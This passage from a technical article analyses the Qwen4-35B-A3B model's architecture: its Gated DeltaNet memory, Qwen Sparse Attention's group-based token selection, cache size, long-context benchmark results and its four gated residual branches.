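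A GDN head has 128 numbers per key and therefore 128 directions at right angles to each other. Yang and colleagues write that such collisions become inevitable once a text has more tokens than that. A text of 1,048,576 tokens has 8,192 for every direction. This is a crude measure, because the layer can skip unimportant tokens by setting β close to zero, and different heads can store different things. Even so, the 15.7 million numbers in the thirty layers come to only 15 per token over a million tokens. The gated attention layers in the table would keep 30,720 per token.

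Decay makes old details harder to preserve. If α averages 0.999, a value that nothing overwrites falls to 37% of its strength after 1,000 tokens and to less than 0.01% after 10,000. To keep half its strength for a million tokens, α would have to average about 0.9999993. Heads can decay at different rates, so some may come close to that.

The memory can thus retain the subject of a long contract, or who the parties are, because the text keeps repeating this information. To recall an account number that appeared only once, half a million tokens back, the model depends on its ten Qwen Sparse Attention layers, which can read individual earlier tokens.

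### Recall tests on recurrent models

Yang and colleagues measured this weakness on models that use GDN and no ordinary attention. They trained each design at 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. They then ran needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model must retrieve a single item hidden in a longer text. The easiest version hides a passkey in repetitive filler. Harder versions use real essays as the filler and hide a number or a UUID, a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits.

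| Hidden item and length of text | DeltaNet | Mamba2 | GDN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey in filler, 8K tokens | 98.8% | 30.4% | 91.8% |
| Number in essays, 4K tokens | 18.6% | 56.2% | 92.2% |
| UUID in essays, 2K tokens | 47.0% | 47.6% | 84.2% |
| UUID in essays, 4K tokens | 22.4% | 4.6% | 27.6% |

The gate is a disadvantage on the passkey test. The repetitive filler contains almost nothing that competes for space, so DeltaNet, which never lets anything decay, does best. In real essays, nearly every sentence contains something the layer might store, so DeltaNet's memory fills up and GDN's ability to clear its memory helps.

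But GDN also fails once the task gets hard enough. It found the number in 29.6% of cases at 8K tokens, though that text was twice as long as anything in training, so limited capacity may not be the only cause. The UUID result is better evidence of limited memory, because GDN returned the identifier correctly in just over a quarter of cases at 4K tokens, a length it had trained on.

On six tasks using real documents cut to 2,000 tokens, GDN averaged 30.6%, compared with 37.0% for an ordinary transformer of the same size. The gap was widest on FDA, a set of questions about details in medical-device filings, where GDN scored 23.7% and the transformer 52.2%. GDN scored slightly higher than the transformer on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. Yang and colleagues attribute most errors in these tasks to repetitive output from small models, which has little to do with the type of memory.

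The paper also tests two hybrids, which alternate recurrent layers with attention to the most recent 2,000 tokens. They averaged 39.0% and 40.1%, above the transformer. The documents had been cut to 2,000 tokens, so each fit within the attention window, and the test doesn't measure how the hybrids perform when the answer lies outside it. The results do show that a model can combine GDN with attention without losing the benefit of either.

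Outside recall, GDN did better than the transformer, averaging 55.3% on language and common-sense tests compared with 52.3%. Thirty layers of GDN may weaken Qwen4's exact recall, but these results give no reason to expect a general loss of ability.

### Three to one, or six to one?

In *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, to find out how many attention layers a hybrid needs. They combined six kinds of linear attention with full attention in ratios from 24:1 to 3:1, and trained versions with no full attention for comparison. They measured recall with RULER, a test suite whose tasks include needle tests, answering questions about documents and tracing a variable through a text. The table gives average scores, from 0 to 1, for three of the designs. HGRN2 is a linear layer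 with a learned gate but no delta rule.

| Linear layers per full attention layer | GDN | DeltaNet | HGRN2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No full attention | 0.356 | 0.320 | 0.203 |
| 24 | 0.341 | 0.417 | 0.303 |
| 12 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.368 |
| 6 | 0.425 | 0.371 | 0.434 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.426 | 0.395 |

An ordinary transformer scored 0.423. GDN matched it with one full attention layer in seven and scored slightly higher with one in four. General language scores hardly changed with the ratio. GDN's stayed between 0.468 and 0.487, and the version without full attention scored highest. Language scores alone would therefore give a developer no reason to include full attention layers.

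Wang and colleagues recommend a ratio between 3:1 and 6:1. Qwen's choice of 3:1 is at the cautious end of that range, and the evidence that it works better than 6:1 is weak. GDN scores only 0.011 higher at 3:1. Differences of a few hundredths may well be chance, since DeltaNet's score drops by 0.065 when the share of attention doubles from 24:1 to 12:1, and HGRN2 does worse at 3:1 than at 6:1. The lower ratio also uses more memory. At 6:1, a forty-layer model would have about six layers with a growing cache instead of ten. With the dimensions of Qwen3.6, the four extra layers take 8 GiB at a million tokens.

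The individual test results provide an argument for the more cautious ratio. The 3:1 GDN hybrid leads the transformer largely because of the simplest test, finding a single item, where it scored 0.875 against 0.559. It scored lower than the transformer when the text contained similar but wrong items (0.293 against 0.332) and when it had to answer questions about documents (0.300 against 0.412). Those tasks are closer to what people do with long inputs, and more attention might help with them. Wang and colleagues did not test any hybrid with more attention than 3:1, so their results can't show whether 2:1 would have closed the gap.

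Recall also depends on the kind of linear layer. RetNet, whose memory decays at a fixed rate, had almost no recall even with full attention layers added. GDN's adjustable gate therefore seems useful in a hybrid, though HGRN2 reached practically the same recall as GDN at a 6:1 ratio without a delta rule.

Other models use different ratios. Wang and colleagues list 7:1 for Jamba, 4:1 for a hybrid based on Mamba2 and 2:1 for RecurrentGemma, whose attention layers cover only a limited window. According to Hugging Face's *Qwen3.5*, Qwen's Chinese competitors Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 instead use multi-head latent attention, which saves memory by compressing cache entries.

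All these comparisons used models that differ from Qwen4-35B-A3B, so the results may not fully carry over to it. Wang and colleagues' largest models had 1.3 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens, 1/256 the length of Qwen4's. Their attention layers also read every earlier token, whereas Qwen4's read only a selection, so its recall from a long text depends on selecting the right tokens.

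## Qwen Sparse Attention: ten layers that read about 2,048 selected tokens

A Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) layer can read any earlier token exactly, but for each new token it reads only about 2,048 earlier tokens. A small component called the indexer selects them.

The SGLang launch post for the August preview, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), describes QSA in detail. SGLang is a server program whose developers worked with Qwen engineers. According to 박정환, who draws on Hugging Face's description, Qwen4-35B-A3B has the same group size and limit on selected tokens. The indexer's internal dimensions below are Flash-Next's and could differ in the smaller model.

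### One query, step by step

Suppose a user pastes in a contract and asks a question, and the newest token is number 10,002. Each QSA layer then takes these steps.

1. The indexer multiplies the token's vector by its own learned matrices, which are separate from those of the main attention. This produces four short queries and one key, each with 128 numbers.
2. It divides the text into groups of four tokens, counting from the beginning, and averages the four keys in each group. Here there are 2,500 complete groups, with two tokens left over.
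3. It rescales each average to a standard size and rotates it with rotary position embedding, using the position of the group's first token.
4. It scores every complete group against the newest token's four queries.
5. The layer keeps the 512 groups with the highest scores, which contain 2,048 tokens, and adds the two leftover tokens.
6. The main attention runs on these 2,050 tokens in the ordinary way.

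The software computes a group's key once, when the group's fourth token arrives, and stores the result, so it does not repeat the averaging for every query.

The score in step 4 is

score of group b = (1/√128) × sum over the four queries of ReLU(query · key of b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the four dot products are 6, −4, 1 and −2 for one group, and 2, 2, 1 and 1 for another. With ReLU the sums are 7 and 6, so the first group ranks higher. Without it they would be 1 and 6, and the second would rank higher. ReLU thus keeps the other three queries' negative scores from cancelling out one query's strong match. The division by √128 scales all scores equally, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

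The layer uses the averaged keys only for ranking. In step 6 it uses the original keys and values of each selected token, so it can still read an account number digit by digit.

All the attention heads in a layer share one ranking. Another recent design, *CISA* (2026), makes a separate selection for each set of heads that share keys and values. QSA layers select independently of one another, as CometAPI's *What is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* explains, so the ten layers together could read up to about 20,500 different tokens for one query, or 2% of a million-token text. Each layer makes a new selection for the next token.

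### What an average can hide

Grouping makes the ranking less precise. If one token in a group of four matches a query with a dot product of 8 and the other three have 0, the group's average key scores 2. A group of four mildly relevant tokens, with 3 each, scores 3 and ranks higher, although the first group contains the strongest match.

The rescaling in step 3 reduces this problem. If the first group's four keys have equal length and are at right angles to each other, their average is half as long as each key. Stretching it back to full length doubles the group's score from 2 to 4. If the second group's four keys are identical, their average already has full length, so its score stays at 3, below the first group's. A group with a single good match can still score lower than a group with several fairly good ones.

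QSA's indexer averages the keys of four tokens before rotating the result. Rotary position embedding turns its fastest pair of numbers by about 57 degrees per token, so if the indexer rotated four identical keys first, they would point in four different directions in that pair, and their average there would be less than half as long. The drawback of averaging first is that the indexer ranks all four tokens as if they were at the first one's position, an error of at most three tokens.

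### From 2,051 tokens to a million

QSA reads every token in a text of up to 2,051 tokens. The first 2,048 tokens form 512 groups, the most the layer can select. The next three are leftovers, which it always reads. Token 2,052 completes a 513th group, so the layer has to drop one.

| Tokens in the context | Groups scored | Tokens read | Share of the context read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,051 | 512 | 2,051 | All |
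| 4,096 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1 in 2 |
| 32,768 | 8,192 | 2,048 | 1 in 16 |
| 262,144 | 65,536 | 2,048 | 1 in 128 |
| 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 2,048 | 1 in 512 |

The second column keeps growing after the third stops because the indexer has to score every group for every new token to find the relevant ones.

This estimate of the computation for one query uses the dimensions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's attention layers, which have 16 query heads of 256 numbers each. For each earlier token, full attention needs 16 × 256 multiplications for the key and the same number for the value, or 8,192 in total. The indexer needs 4 × 128 = 512 per group, or 128 per earlier token, which is 64 times fewer. At 1,048,576 tokens, one layer's work for one new token is as follows.

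| | Full attention | QSA |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for scoring groups | None | 134 million |
| Multiplications for attention | 8.6 billion | 17 million |
| Data read from the cache | 2 GiB | 68 MiB |

QSA needs about 57 times fewer multiplications and reads about 30 times less data. The indexer accounts for nearly nine tenths of the remaining work.

By this count, the indexer overtakes the attention step at 131,072 tokens. SGLang's developers put the point much earlier, writing that beyond a few thousand tokens the indexer determines how long a QSA layer takes to run. Their observation is the better guide to actual running time, because the count leaves out the search for the 512 highest scores, which also takes longer as the number of groups rises, and because graphics cards run some kinds of calculation more efficiently than others.

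During prefill, every token in the prompt needs its own ranking. A prompt of n tokens requires about n²/8 group scores per layer, or 137 billion for a million tokens. That is a quarter of what scoring tokens individually would require, but doubling the prompt still quadruples the number. Other sparse designs have the same problem, and researchers are trying to avoid scoring everything. *AttentionIndex* (2026), for example, replaces the full scan with a search index and measures how many of the correct top entries the faster method still finds.

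Qwen's measured gains are smaller than the multiplication count suggests. According to CometAPI, a company that sells access to models, Qwen reports that the QSA attention code runs up to 7.6 times faster in prefill and 4.9 times faster in decode at a million tokens, presumably compared with full attention. Reading 512 small groups scattered across memory is less efficient than reading one continuous block, and finding the best groups also takes time. The speedup for the whole model must be smaller than these figures, because QSA doesn't speed up the experts or the GDN layers.

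CometAPI also reports that Flash-Next as a whole processed million-token prompts at 8.6 times the rate of the older Qwen3.7-Plus when 90% of each prompt was already in the cache. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of QSA, because Flash-Next has 6 billion active parameters and Qwen3.7-Plus has 17 billion, so Flash-Next would be faster even with the same kind of attention.

### Why unread tokens stay in the cache

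A token that a QSA layer skips now may be essential later. While the model summarises a contract's payment terms, the termination clause may rank far below the top 512 groups. If the user then asks how to end the contract, that clause should rank near the top, but the layer can read it only if the software has kept the clause's keys and values.

Sparse attention therefore reduces calculation and the amount of data read, but normally not the amount stored. LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026) notes that sparse attention in general has to keep the full cache in the graphics card's memory for fast access, even though each step uses little of it. QSA stores slightly more than full attention because it adds the indexer's group keys to the ordinary cache.

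The unread keys and values can be stored outside the graphics card's memory. *HiSparse* (2026), a related paper, proposes keeping the indexer's keys on the card, since they are far smaller than the main keys and values, while software manages the rest across different kinds of memory. For QSA with Qwen3.6's dimensions, the selected keys and values for each generated token take up 4 MiB per layer, or 40 MiB for all ten layers. *FlashMemory-DeepSeek-V4* goes further by predicting which parts of the text the model will need soon and keeping only those on the card. Both methods need additional software, and a wrong prediction would cause a delay or a missing passage.

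Having two caches can also cause errors. The local-inference program llama.cpp keeps the indexer's keys in a separate cache from the attention cache. In an earlier version of its code for the Qwen4 preview, the two caches could get out of sync, so the indexer's choices pointed to the wrong entries. The indexer could rank the right passage first and the attention step would still read something else. The developers fixed this by making both caches use the same slots.

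### The cache at 32K, 262K and a million tokens

The size of the cache in bytes is

2 × attention layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens + indexer's cache

A KV head is one set of keys and values. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has no indexer, the formula gives 2 × 10 × 2 × 256 × 2 = 20,480 bytes per token at 16 bits.

Each QSA layer stores one indexer key of 128 numbers per group of four tokens. At two bytes per number, that is 256 bytes per group, or 64 bytes per token, and 640 bytes per token across the ten layers. This matches the 80% reduction in the indexer's cache that SGLang's developers report from discarding the individual tokens' index keys after averaging them. Keeping those keys would add 256 bytes per token in each layer, raising the total from 64 to 320.

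The number and size of KV heads in Qwen4-35B-A3B are uncertain because both are missing from the specifications that 박정환 takes from the model card. The most natural assumption is that they match Qwen3.6, which has the same hidden size and number of layers. The head size is probably 256, since the much smaller *Qwen3.5 4B* also uses that value. But that model has four KV heads, so Qwen does vary their number. The table includes a second version of Qwen4 with only one KV head to show how much the results depend on this number.

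| Tokens | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Qwen4-35B-A3B, if it has two KV heads | Qwen4-35B-A3B, if it has one | Forty full attention layers, two KV heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.63 GiB | 0.64 GiB | 0.33 GiB | 2.5 GiB |
| 262,144 | 5.0 GiB | 5.2 GiB | 2.7 GiB | 20 GiB |
| 1,048,576 | 20.0 GiB | 20.6 GiB | 10.6 GiB | 80 GiB |

The GDN layers add about 60 MiB to the first three columns at any context length. The Qwen3.6 figure for a million tokens applies when the user has switched on YaRN.

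Software can also store the cache at lower precision. A compressed version of the preview model, *Qwen3.8 Flash Next NVFP4*, stores the keys and values in eight bits. With two KV heads, this would reduce Qwen4's cache at a million tokens from 20.6 to about 10.6 GiB, if the indexer's keys stay at 16 bits. Qwen3.6 can do the same, so the comparison between the two models hardly changes.

### Is the cache much smaller?

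According to 박정환's summary of Qwen's model card, the mix of linear and sparse attention speeds up the processing of long inputs and keeps the cache small. Whether this is true depends on the model used for comparison.

The cache is about a quarter of the size that forty full attention layers would need, but that saving comes entirely from the GDN layers, which Qwen3.6 already had. If the KV heads are the same, the new model's cache is about 3% larger than Qwen3.6's. SGLang's developers likewise attribute Flash-Next's cache saving to its mix of layers, since only 12 of the 48 store growing keys and values and QSA discards none of them.

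Qwen's claim could still hold against Qwen3.6 if the team reduced the number or size of the KV heads. With one KV head instead of two, the cache would be about half as large. That change would be separate from sparse attention and would also work with full attention. Anyone with the model files can check by putting `num_key_value_heads` and `head_dim` from the configuration into the formula.

QSA reduces how much of the cache the hardware has to read for each generated token. At a million tokens, Qwen3.6 reads all 20 GiB. Qwen4, with the same heads, reads the indexer's 640 MiB and 40 MiB of selected keys and values. This makes long contexts faster, but the computer still has to store the whole cache.

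The card links the same design to the model's native context of a million tokens. The preview, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, also combines GDN with QSA, but according to NVIDIA its native context is 262,144 tokens and it needs YaRN to reach a million. This suggests that Qwen4-35B-A3B's longer native context also depends on how Qwen trained it.

### DeepSeek's token-by-token selection

QSA is a variation on DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and used in its model DeepSeek-V3.2. In that design too, a small learned indexer scores the earlier text and the main attention reads the best 2,048 tokens. The score of an earlier token s is

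score of s = sum over the indexer's queries of weight × ReLU(query · key of s)

The main difference, as Raschka, in *Qwen Sparse Attention*, points out, is that DSA ranks individual tokens and QSA ranks groups of four.

| | QSA | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of selection | Group of four tokens | Single token |
| Keys to score per query at 1,048,576 tokens | 262,144 | 1,048,576 |
| Selection limit | 512 groups, or 2,048 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
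| Leftover tokens | Up to three, always read | No such rule |
| Combining the indexer's queries | Plain sum | Sum with learned weights |

The group size matters most when relevant tokens are far apart. Suppose the answer to a question depends on 600 error codes scattered through a long log, each a single token in a different group. DSA can select all 600 and 1,448 other tokens, but QSA can select at most 512 groups, so it misses at least 88 of the codes in any one layer, even if the indexer ranks the groups perfectly. The loss is small when the relevant tokens are next to each other. A 12-token account number occupies three or four groups, and any extra tokens at either end may help to identify it.

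DSA's learned weights let the layer emphasise different indexer queries for different tokens. Doubling the length of a query vector doubles its contribution to the score, so a QSA layer can still achieve the effect of a positive weight by producing longer or shorter queries, provided that nothing later rescales them. A negative weight would be harder to imitate, because ReLU makes every contribution in QSA zero or positive.

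The two designs also store different things. DeepSeek combines DSA with multi-head latent attention. Raschka's *DeepSeek Sparse Attention* explains that latent attention compresses what the cache stores, while DSA changes which entries the model reads. QSA also changes which entries the model reads, but Qwen leaves the keys and values uncompressed and saves memory by having few layers that need them.

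DeepSeek later moved closer to grouping. According to *StreamIndex* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026), DeepSeek's Compressed Sparse Attention scores compressed keys and reads only the selected ones. An older DeepSeek design, Native Sparse Attention, already scored blocks of tokens by one compressed key per block. It also had a sliding window, a separate branch that always reads the most recent tokens. *CISA* also reserves space for a recent window.

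QSA has no such window. It always reads the one to three tokens of an unfinished group, but it reads other recent text, even the previous sentence, only if the indexer selects it as part of the 512 groups. The indexer can learn to rank recent groups highly because their keys carry position information. The GDN layers before each QSA layer also process every token in order, so recent text influences the result even when a QSA layer does not select it.

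### Evidence on the selection

Neither SGLang's launch post nor Raschka's article reports an ablation of QSA, a test that changes one component and keeps everything else the same. The results that CometAPI relays from Qwen concern speed. To measure how QSA affects model quality, researchers would have to train the same model twice, once with QSA and once with full attention in every fourth layer. Further ablations could vary the group size or the number of selected groups.

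Ordinary benchmark scores can't establish how much QSA's selection affects accuracy. When the prompt and answer together are within 2,051 tokens, QSA reads every token, so the selection can't cause errors. Its effect would appear only at longer lengths, where comparing Qwen3.6 with Qwen4 can't separate it from the effects of the other changes.

Because the weights are open, a developer can run an experiment that takes less compute, replacing the selection with full attention in the finished model and comparing the answers on long texts. If the model found facts with full attention that it missed with QSA, the indexer would be the likely cause. Equally good answers would be weaker evidence that the indexer misses nothing useful, because the model's weights have adapted to reading selected tokens and may not benefit from the others.

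The multi-token prediction module also has a QSA layer, whose indexer would normally rank all the groups again for each drafted token. In one test, SGLang's developers had the module reuse the ranking from the last accepted token and add only the newly drafted tokens to the selection. The main model accepted as many drafted tokens as before, so a query's highest-ranked groups seem to change little over a few tokens.

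This test could hardly have harmed the final text, because the main model still ran its own indexer when it checked the drafts. *CISA* uses a similar idea in a riskier way. During prefill, the main model itself uses one selection for several neighbouring tokens, and no later check corrects a poor choice.

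## How well the model uses very long inputs

Qwen4-35B-A3B accepts up to 1,048,576 tokens, but it can still miss relevant information in a prompt of that length. Testers measure how well a model uses long text by repeating the same question with more and more text around the relevant facts and tracking how accuracy changes. The result depends heavily on the kind of question.

### One fact, similar facts, scattered facts

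Suppose the prompt is a year of maintenance reports from a hotel, half a million tokens long.

In the easiest test, the tester inserts one fact, such as "The code for the boiler room is 4471", somewhere in the reports and asks for the code at the end. Nothing else in the text resembles that sentence, and the question repeats its wording. The sentence is therefore an obvious match for the indexer in a Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) layer, which selects the groups of four tokens that the layer reads.

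The test becomes harder when the text contains similar facts. Suppose the reports give codes for forty rooms, the staff changed the boiler room's code three times, and the question is which code was valid in June. The sentences with codes occupy fewer than 200 groups, so a QSA layer can include them all within its limit of 512. The difficulty then lies mostly in the attention step, which has to distinguish the right code from the wrong ones.

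A question such as "Which floor had the most water leaks?" is harder still, because no single sentence contains the answer. The model has to find every report of a leak and count the reports for each floor. Small error rates add up. If there are ten reports and the model finds any one of them 95% of the time, it will find all ten only about 60% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

RULER, the test suite that Wang and colleagues used for their hybrids, mixes these kinds of question. Eight of its thirteen standard tasks are needle tests, and two require counting to find the most frequent words in the input. A model that failed both counting tasks but got full marks on the rest would still average about 85%.

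### Scores for Qwen4-35B-A3B

In the first days after the release, long-input scores for Qwen4-35B-A3B were not readily available from Qwen or outside testers at any length, including 32,768, 262,144 and the full 1,048,576 tokens, though some may have been published in less visible places. According to 박정환's summary of the model card, Qwen's statements about long inputs concern speed, cache size and maximum length. Qwen also promises better results on long-running agent tasks, but an agent can work for hours without needing a detail from 500,000 tokens earlier.

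Testing the model would not cost much. 박정환 cites the Singapore page of Qwen's cloud service for a price of $0.06 per million input tokens. If that price also applies to the longest prompts, 500 full-length questions would cost about $31, plus a little for the answers. Home users will often be limited to shorter tests. One set-up for the RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card with 32 GB of memory, restricts the cache to 32,768 tokens. QSA already skips fifteen of every sixteen tokens at that length, so even a short test would reveal something about how it selects tokens.

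Accuracy figures are just as hard to find for the two larger models with the same mix of layers, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Qwen4-Max. For Flash-Next, the best place to look is Qwen's technical report, which includes ablations, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026). If one of these tests QSA, it would be better evidence on sparse attention than any comparison between finished models. It still would not show how Qwen4-35B-A3B performs at a million tokens, since Flash-Next has a native context of 262,144 tokens.

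### What other models score at a million tokens

Wizwand, a site that compiles benchmark results, lists RULER scores from February 2026 for four models on its page *Long-context Evaluation on RULER ultra-long context official (Context Length Sweep)*. None is a Qwen4 model, but one has a similar design.

| Model | Attention | 128K tokens | 512K tokens | 1,000K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Linear and full, 3:1 | 96.0 | 86.9 | 80.3 |
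| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Full in every layer | 93.9 | 90.9 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Full in every layer | 89.1 | 78.4 | 72.8 |
| MiniCPM-SALA (9B) | Linear and sparse, 3:1 | 89.4 | 87.1 | 86.3 |

Like Qwen4, MiniCPM-SALA has three linear attention layers for every sparse one, though both kinds differ in detail from Qwen's. Its score drops only 3.1 points between 128K and 1,000K tokens, while the scores of the three Qwen models drop by between 9.4 and 16.3. It also scores 81.6 at two million tokens, the only result in the table at that length. A model with no full attention layers can therefore do well on RULER at a million tokens.

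That doesn't show that sparse attention caused the good score. The three Qwen models have a native context of 262,144 tokens, so their scores in the last two columns are for contexts extended beyond that length. Training on longer texts might have prevented much of the decline. If so, Qwen4-35B-A3B should benefit too, because its native context is a million tokens.

The table also provides some evidence that Gated DeltaNet (GDN) does not make scores fall more as inputs get longer. Qwen3-Next, which uses GDN in three quarters of its layers, loses 15.7 points over this range. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about the same number of active parameters but uses full attention in every layer, loses 16.3.

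### Finding facts and reasoning about them

Scores are much lower when the questions require reasoning. AA-LCR, a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, has 100 questions, each about a set of real documents that averages roughly 100,000 tokens. LongBench v2 has multiple-choice questions with four options, so guessing alone gives 25%. The score below for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B comes from Wizwand's *Long Context & Context Learning on AA-LCR*, and the others come from a table on the model card that Mirai published with its compressed copy of Qwen3.5-4B.

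| Model | AA-LCR | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 58.5 | Not given |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 57.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 51.7 | 48.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49.0 | 44.8 |

Qwen3-Next scores 96 on RULER at 128K tokens but only 51.7 on AA-LCR, which uses texts of similar length. The results are for different versions of the model, and the AA-LCR score is for the one that reasons at length before answering. A high needle-in-a-haystack score for Qwen4-35B-A3B would therefore be weak evidence that it can analyse a long report.

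Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score of 58.5 is the most useful figure for judging QSA, because that model has the same nominal size and layer pattern as Qwen4-35B-A3B but uses full attention where Qwen4 uses QSA. At 100,000 tokens, a QSA layer reads about one token in 49. If Qwen4 scored far below 58.5, there would be good reason to suspect this token selection. A higher score would be harder to interpret, because better training could make up for losses from the selection.

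With 100 questions, chance in which questions are chosen gives a standard error of about five points, so a gap of a few points in either direction would not be meaningful. This may be why the 9B model scored higher than the 35B model, although the two scores could also come from different test set-ups.

### Sparse and full attention compared

In September 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which it made by training DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a finished model with full attention, further with DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). It reported roughly equal scores for the two models on its usual benchmarks. The comparison is fairly clean, and it is good evidence that a model can attend to only 2,048 selected tokens per query without a general loss of quality. But DSA ranks tokens one at a time, so the result doesn't show whether ranking them in groups of four also preserves quality.

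Qwen's flagships, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen4-Max, both have 2.4 trillion parameters and use GDN in three of every four layers. The fourth layer uses gated full attention in Qwen3.8-Max and QSA in Qwen4-Max. Qwen tested both models before training them further for conversation or tasks, measuring how many bits each needed to predict one byte of text. According to 박정환's article on Qwen4-Max, the newer model needed about 5 to 13% fewer bits in all four subject areas, despite having a quarter fewer active parameters. In general knowledge, the figure fell from 0.560 to 0.486 bits per byte.

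The model still got better at predicting text after the change to QSA. But Qwen changed the residual path and the embeddings at the same time, and long-range recall barely affects this measure. Suppose a 100,000-byte document gives a ten-digit account number on its first page and repeats it near the end. A model that can't recall the number has to guess all ten digits, which adds about 33 bits to its total loss. Averaged over the document, that is 0.0003 bits per byte, less than a two-hundredth of the improvement Qwen measured.

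### A relevant token among three irrelevant ones

QSA could miss a fact because averaging can rank a group too low when only one of its tokens is relevant, even after rescaling. This matters more in longer texts, because more groups compete for the same 512 places. For example, if averaging lowers the relevant group's score so far that 0.5% of the other groups rank above it, the group is left out once there are at least 102,400 others.

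| Tokens in the context | Groups | Groups ranked above the relevant one | Does the layer read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 8,192 | 41 | Yes |
| 262,144 | 65,536 | 328 | Yes |
| 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 1,311 | No |

In this example, the layer loses the fact at about 410,000 tokens, so good results at 262,144 tokens would not guarantee good results at a million. Full attention has no such cut-off, but it also works less well on long inputs because more irrelevant tokens take a share of the softmax weights.

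However, relevant tokens rarely occur alone. The boiler-room sentence covers several groups, and any of them may rank high enough for the model to retrieve part of the sentence. By the time a token reaches the first QSA layer, three GDN layers have mixed information from earlier tokens into its vector, so the key of "4471" can reflect the words "boiler room". The riskiest cases are probably single tokens that change the meaning of a passage, such as a "not" in a contract, or one cell in a large table of numbers.

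Each of the ten QSA layers makes its own selection, so one layer can select a fact that another missed. If each layer independently missed the fact 30% of the time, all ten would miss it only about six times in a million. But the misses are unlikely to be independent, because the software counts groups from the beginning of the text, and a token therefore has the same three neighbours in every layer and for every generated token. A fact selected only in a late layer may also be of limited use. After layer 40, for instance, the model has no attention layers left in which to combine it with other facts.

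The problem is fairly easy to test because the grouping is fixed. Adding one, two or three meaningless tokens to the start of the prompt moves every group boundary and gives the relevant token different neighbours. If the model's answers to many questions changed between right and wrong depending on the shift, averaging would be a likely cause.

### More relevant tokens than one selection can hold

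Other questions need more of the text than a layer can read at once. The limit is tightest for scattered tokens, because a layer can reach only 512 of them if each is in a different group. Suppose the hotel's reports contain 1,200 invoices and the question asks for the sum of their amounts. Even if each amount were a single token, one layer could read at most 43% of them in one step.

The usual reply is that the model can answer in several steps, because every QSA layer makes a new selection for each generated token. The model can list the January invoices, write down a subtotal, and go on to February. With 100 invoices a month, each selection can easily hold one month's invoices, and the subtotals stay in the context for the final sum.

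This works only if the model proceeds that way, and it can make an error each time it copies an amount. At 99.9% accuracy per invoice, the chance of getting all 1,200 right is about 30%. The approach also needs a long answer. According to 박정환, Qwen says the new model thinks more briefly at every level of reasoning effort. That reduces the computation needed for most tasks, but it also means fewer new selections per question.

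The model also makes selections while it reads the prompt, including at each invoice, so its layers could in principle build up partial results before it reaches the question. They can do this much better if the model has already read the question, which is a reason to put the question before a long document as well as after it.

There is little evidence on how much the selections vary. The test by SGLang's developers with Flash-Next's drafting module suggests that the selections change little over a few tokens. This doesn't refute the reply, because moving from January to February takes far more than a few tokens, and the selections may well change by then. Because the weights are open, a developer could record which groups each layer selects while the model adds up the invoices, and count how many of the 1,200 the model reads.

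Full attention doesn't fully solve such questions either. A layer that gives equal weight to 1,200 amounts produces their average, and the model still has to work out how many there were. A fair test would give the same invoices to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose ten attention layers attend to every token, and keep the prompt within 262,144 tokens so that the older model doesn't need YaRN.

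## Four residual branches and the n-gram lookup table

Outside attention, Qwen4-35B-A3B has two parts that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B lacks: four parallel branches that carry each token's information between layers, and an n-gram table whose stored vectors the model adds to the branches at layer 2.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the four residual branches and the n-gram lookup table used in the preview model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and reports tests of each. The paper also tests the model with Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) and with full attention. On RULER texts of 512K to a million tokens, the model scored 93.0 with QSA and 90.1 with full attention. On a harder test with eight similar items, it scored only 26.4 with QSA and 20.7 with full attention at a million tokens, so QSA's selection is not the main reason for the low scores.

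### One running sum for eighty blocks

In Qwen3.6, the two blocks of each layer, attention and the mixture of experts, add their outputs to a single running sum x:

new x = x + block(rescaled x)

The first x on the right is the residual connection. It gives every block a direct path to the end of the model, so corrections can reach layer 1 during training without passing through all the layers above it.

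With a single residual stream, all eighty blocks would add their outputs to the same 2,048 numbers, so a late block that needs early information would have to separate it from everything added since. If the outputs had equal lengths and were at right angles to each other, the first block's output would be only 11% as long as the final sum. Additional branches let the model store early information separately.

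### How a block reads and writes the branches

In Qwen4's gated residual, each of the four branches has 2,048 numbers. A block uses them as follows.

1. It rescales each branch separately.
2. It joins the four into one vector of 8,192 numbers, and a learned matrix compresses this vector to 256 numbers.
3. A second matrix expands the 256 numbers to 8,192 again, and a sigmoid function turns each into a gate between 0 and 1.
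4. The block multiplies every number in the rescaled branches by its own gate and averages the four branches. The result is its input, a vector of 2,048 numbers.
5. After its calculation, the block adds its output to all four branches, multiplied by a different factor between 0 and 2 for each.

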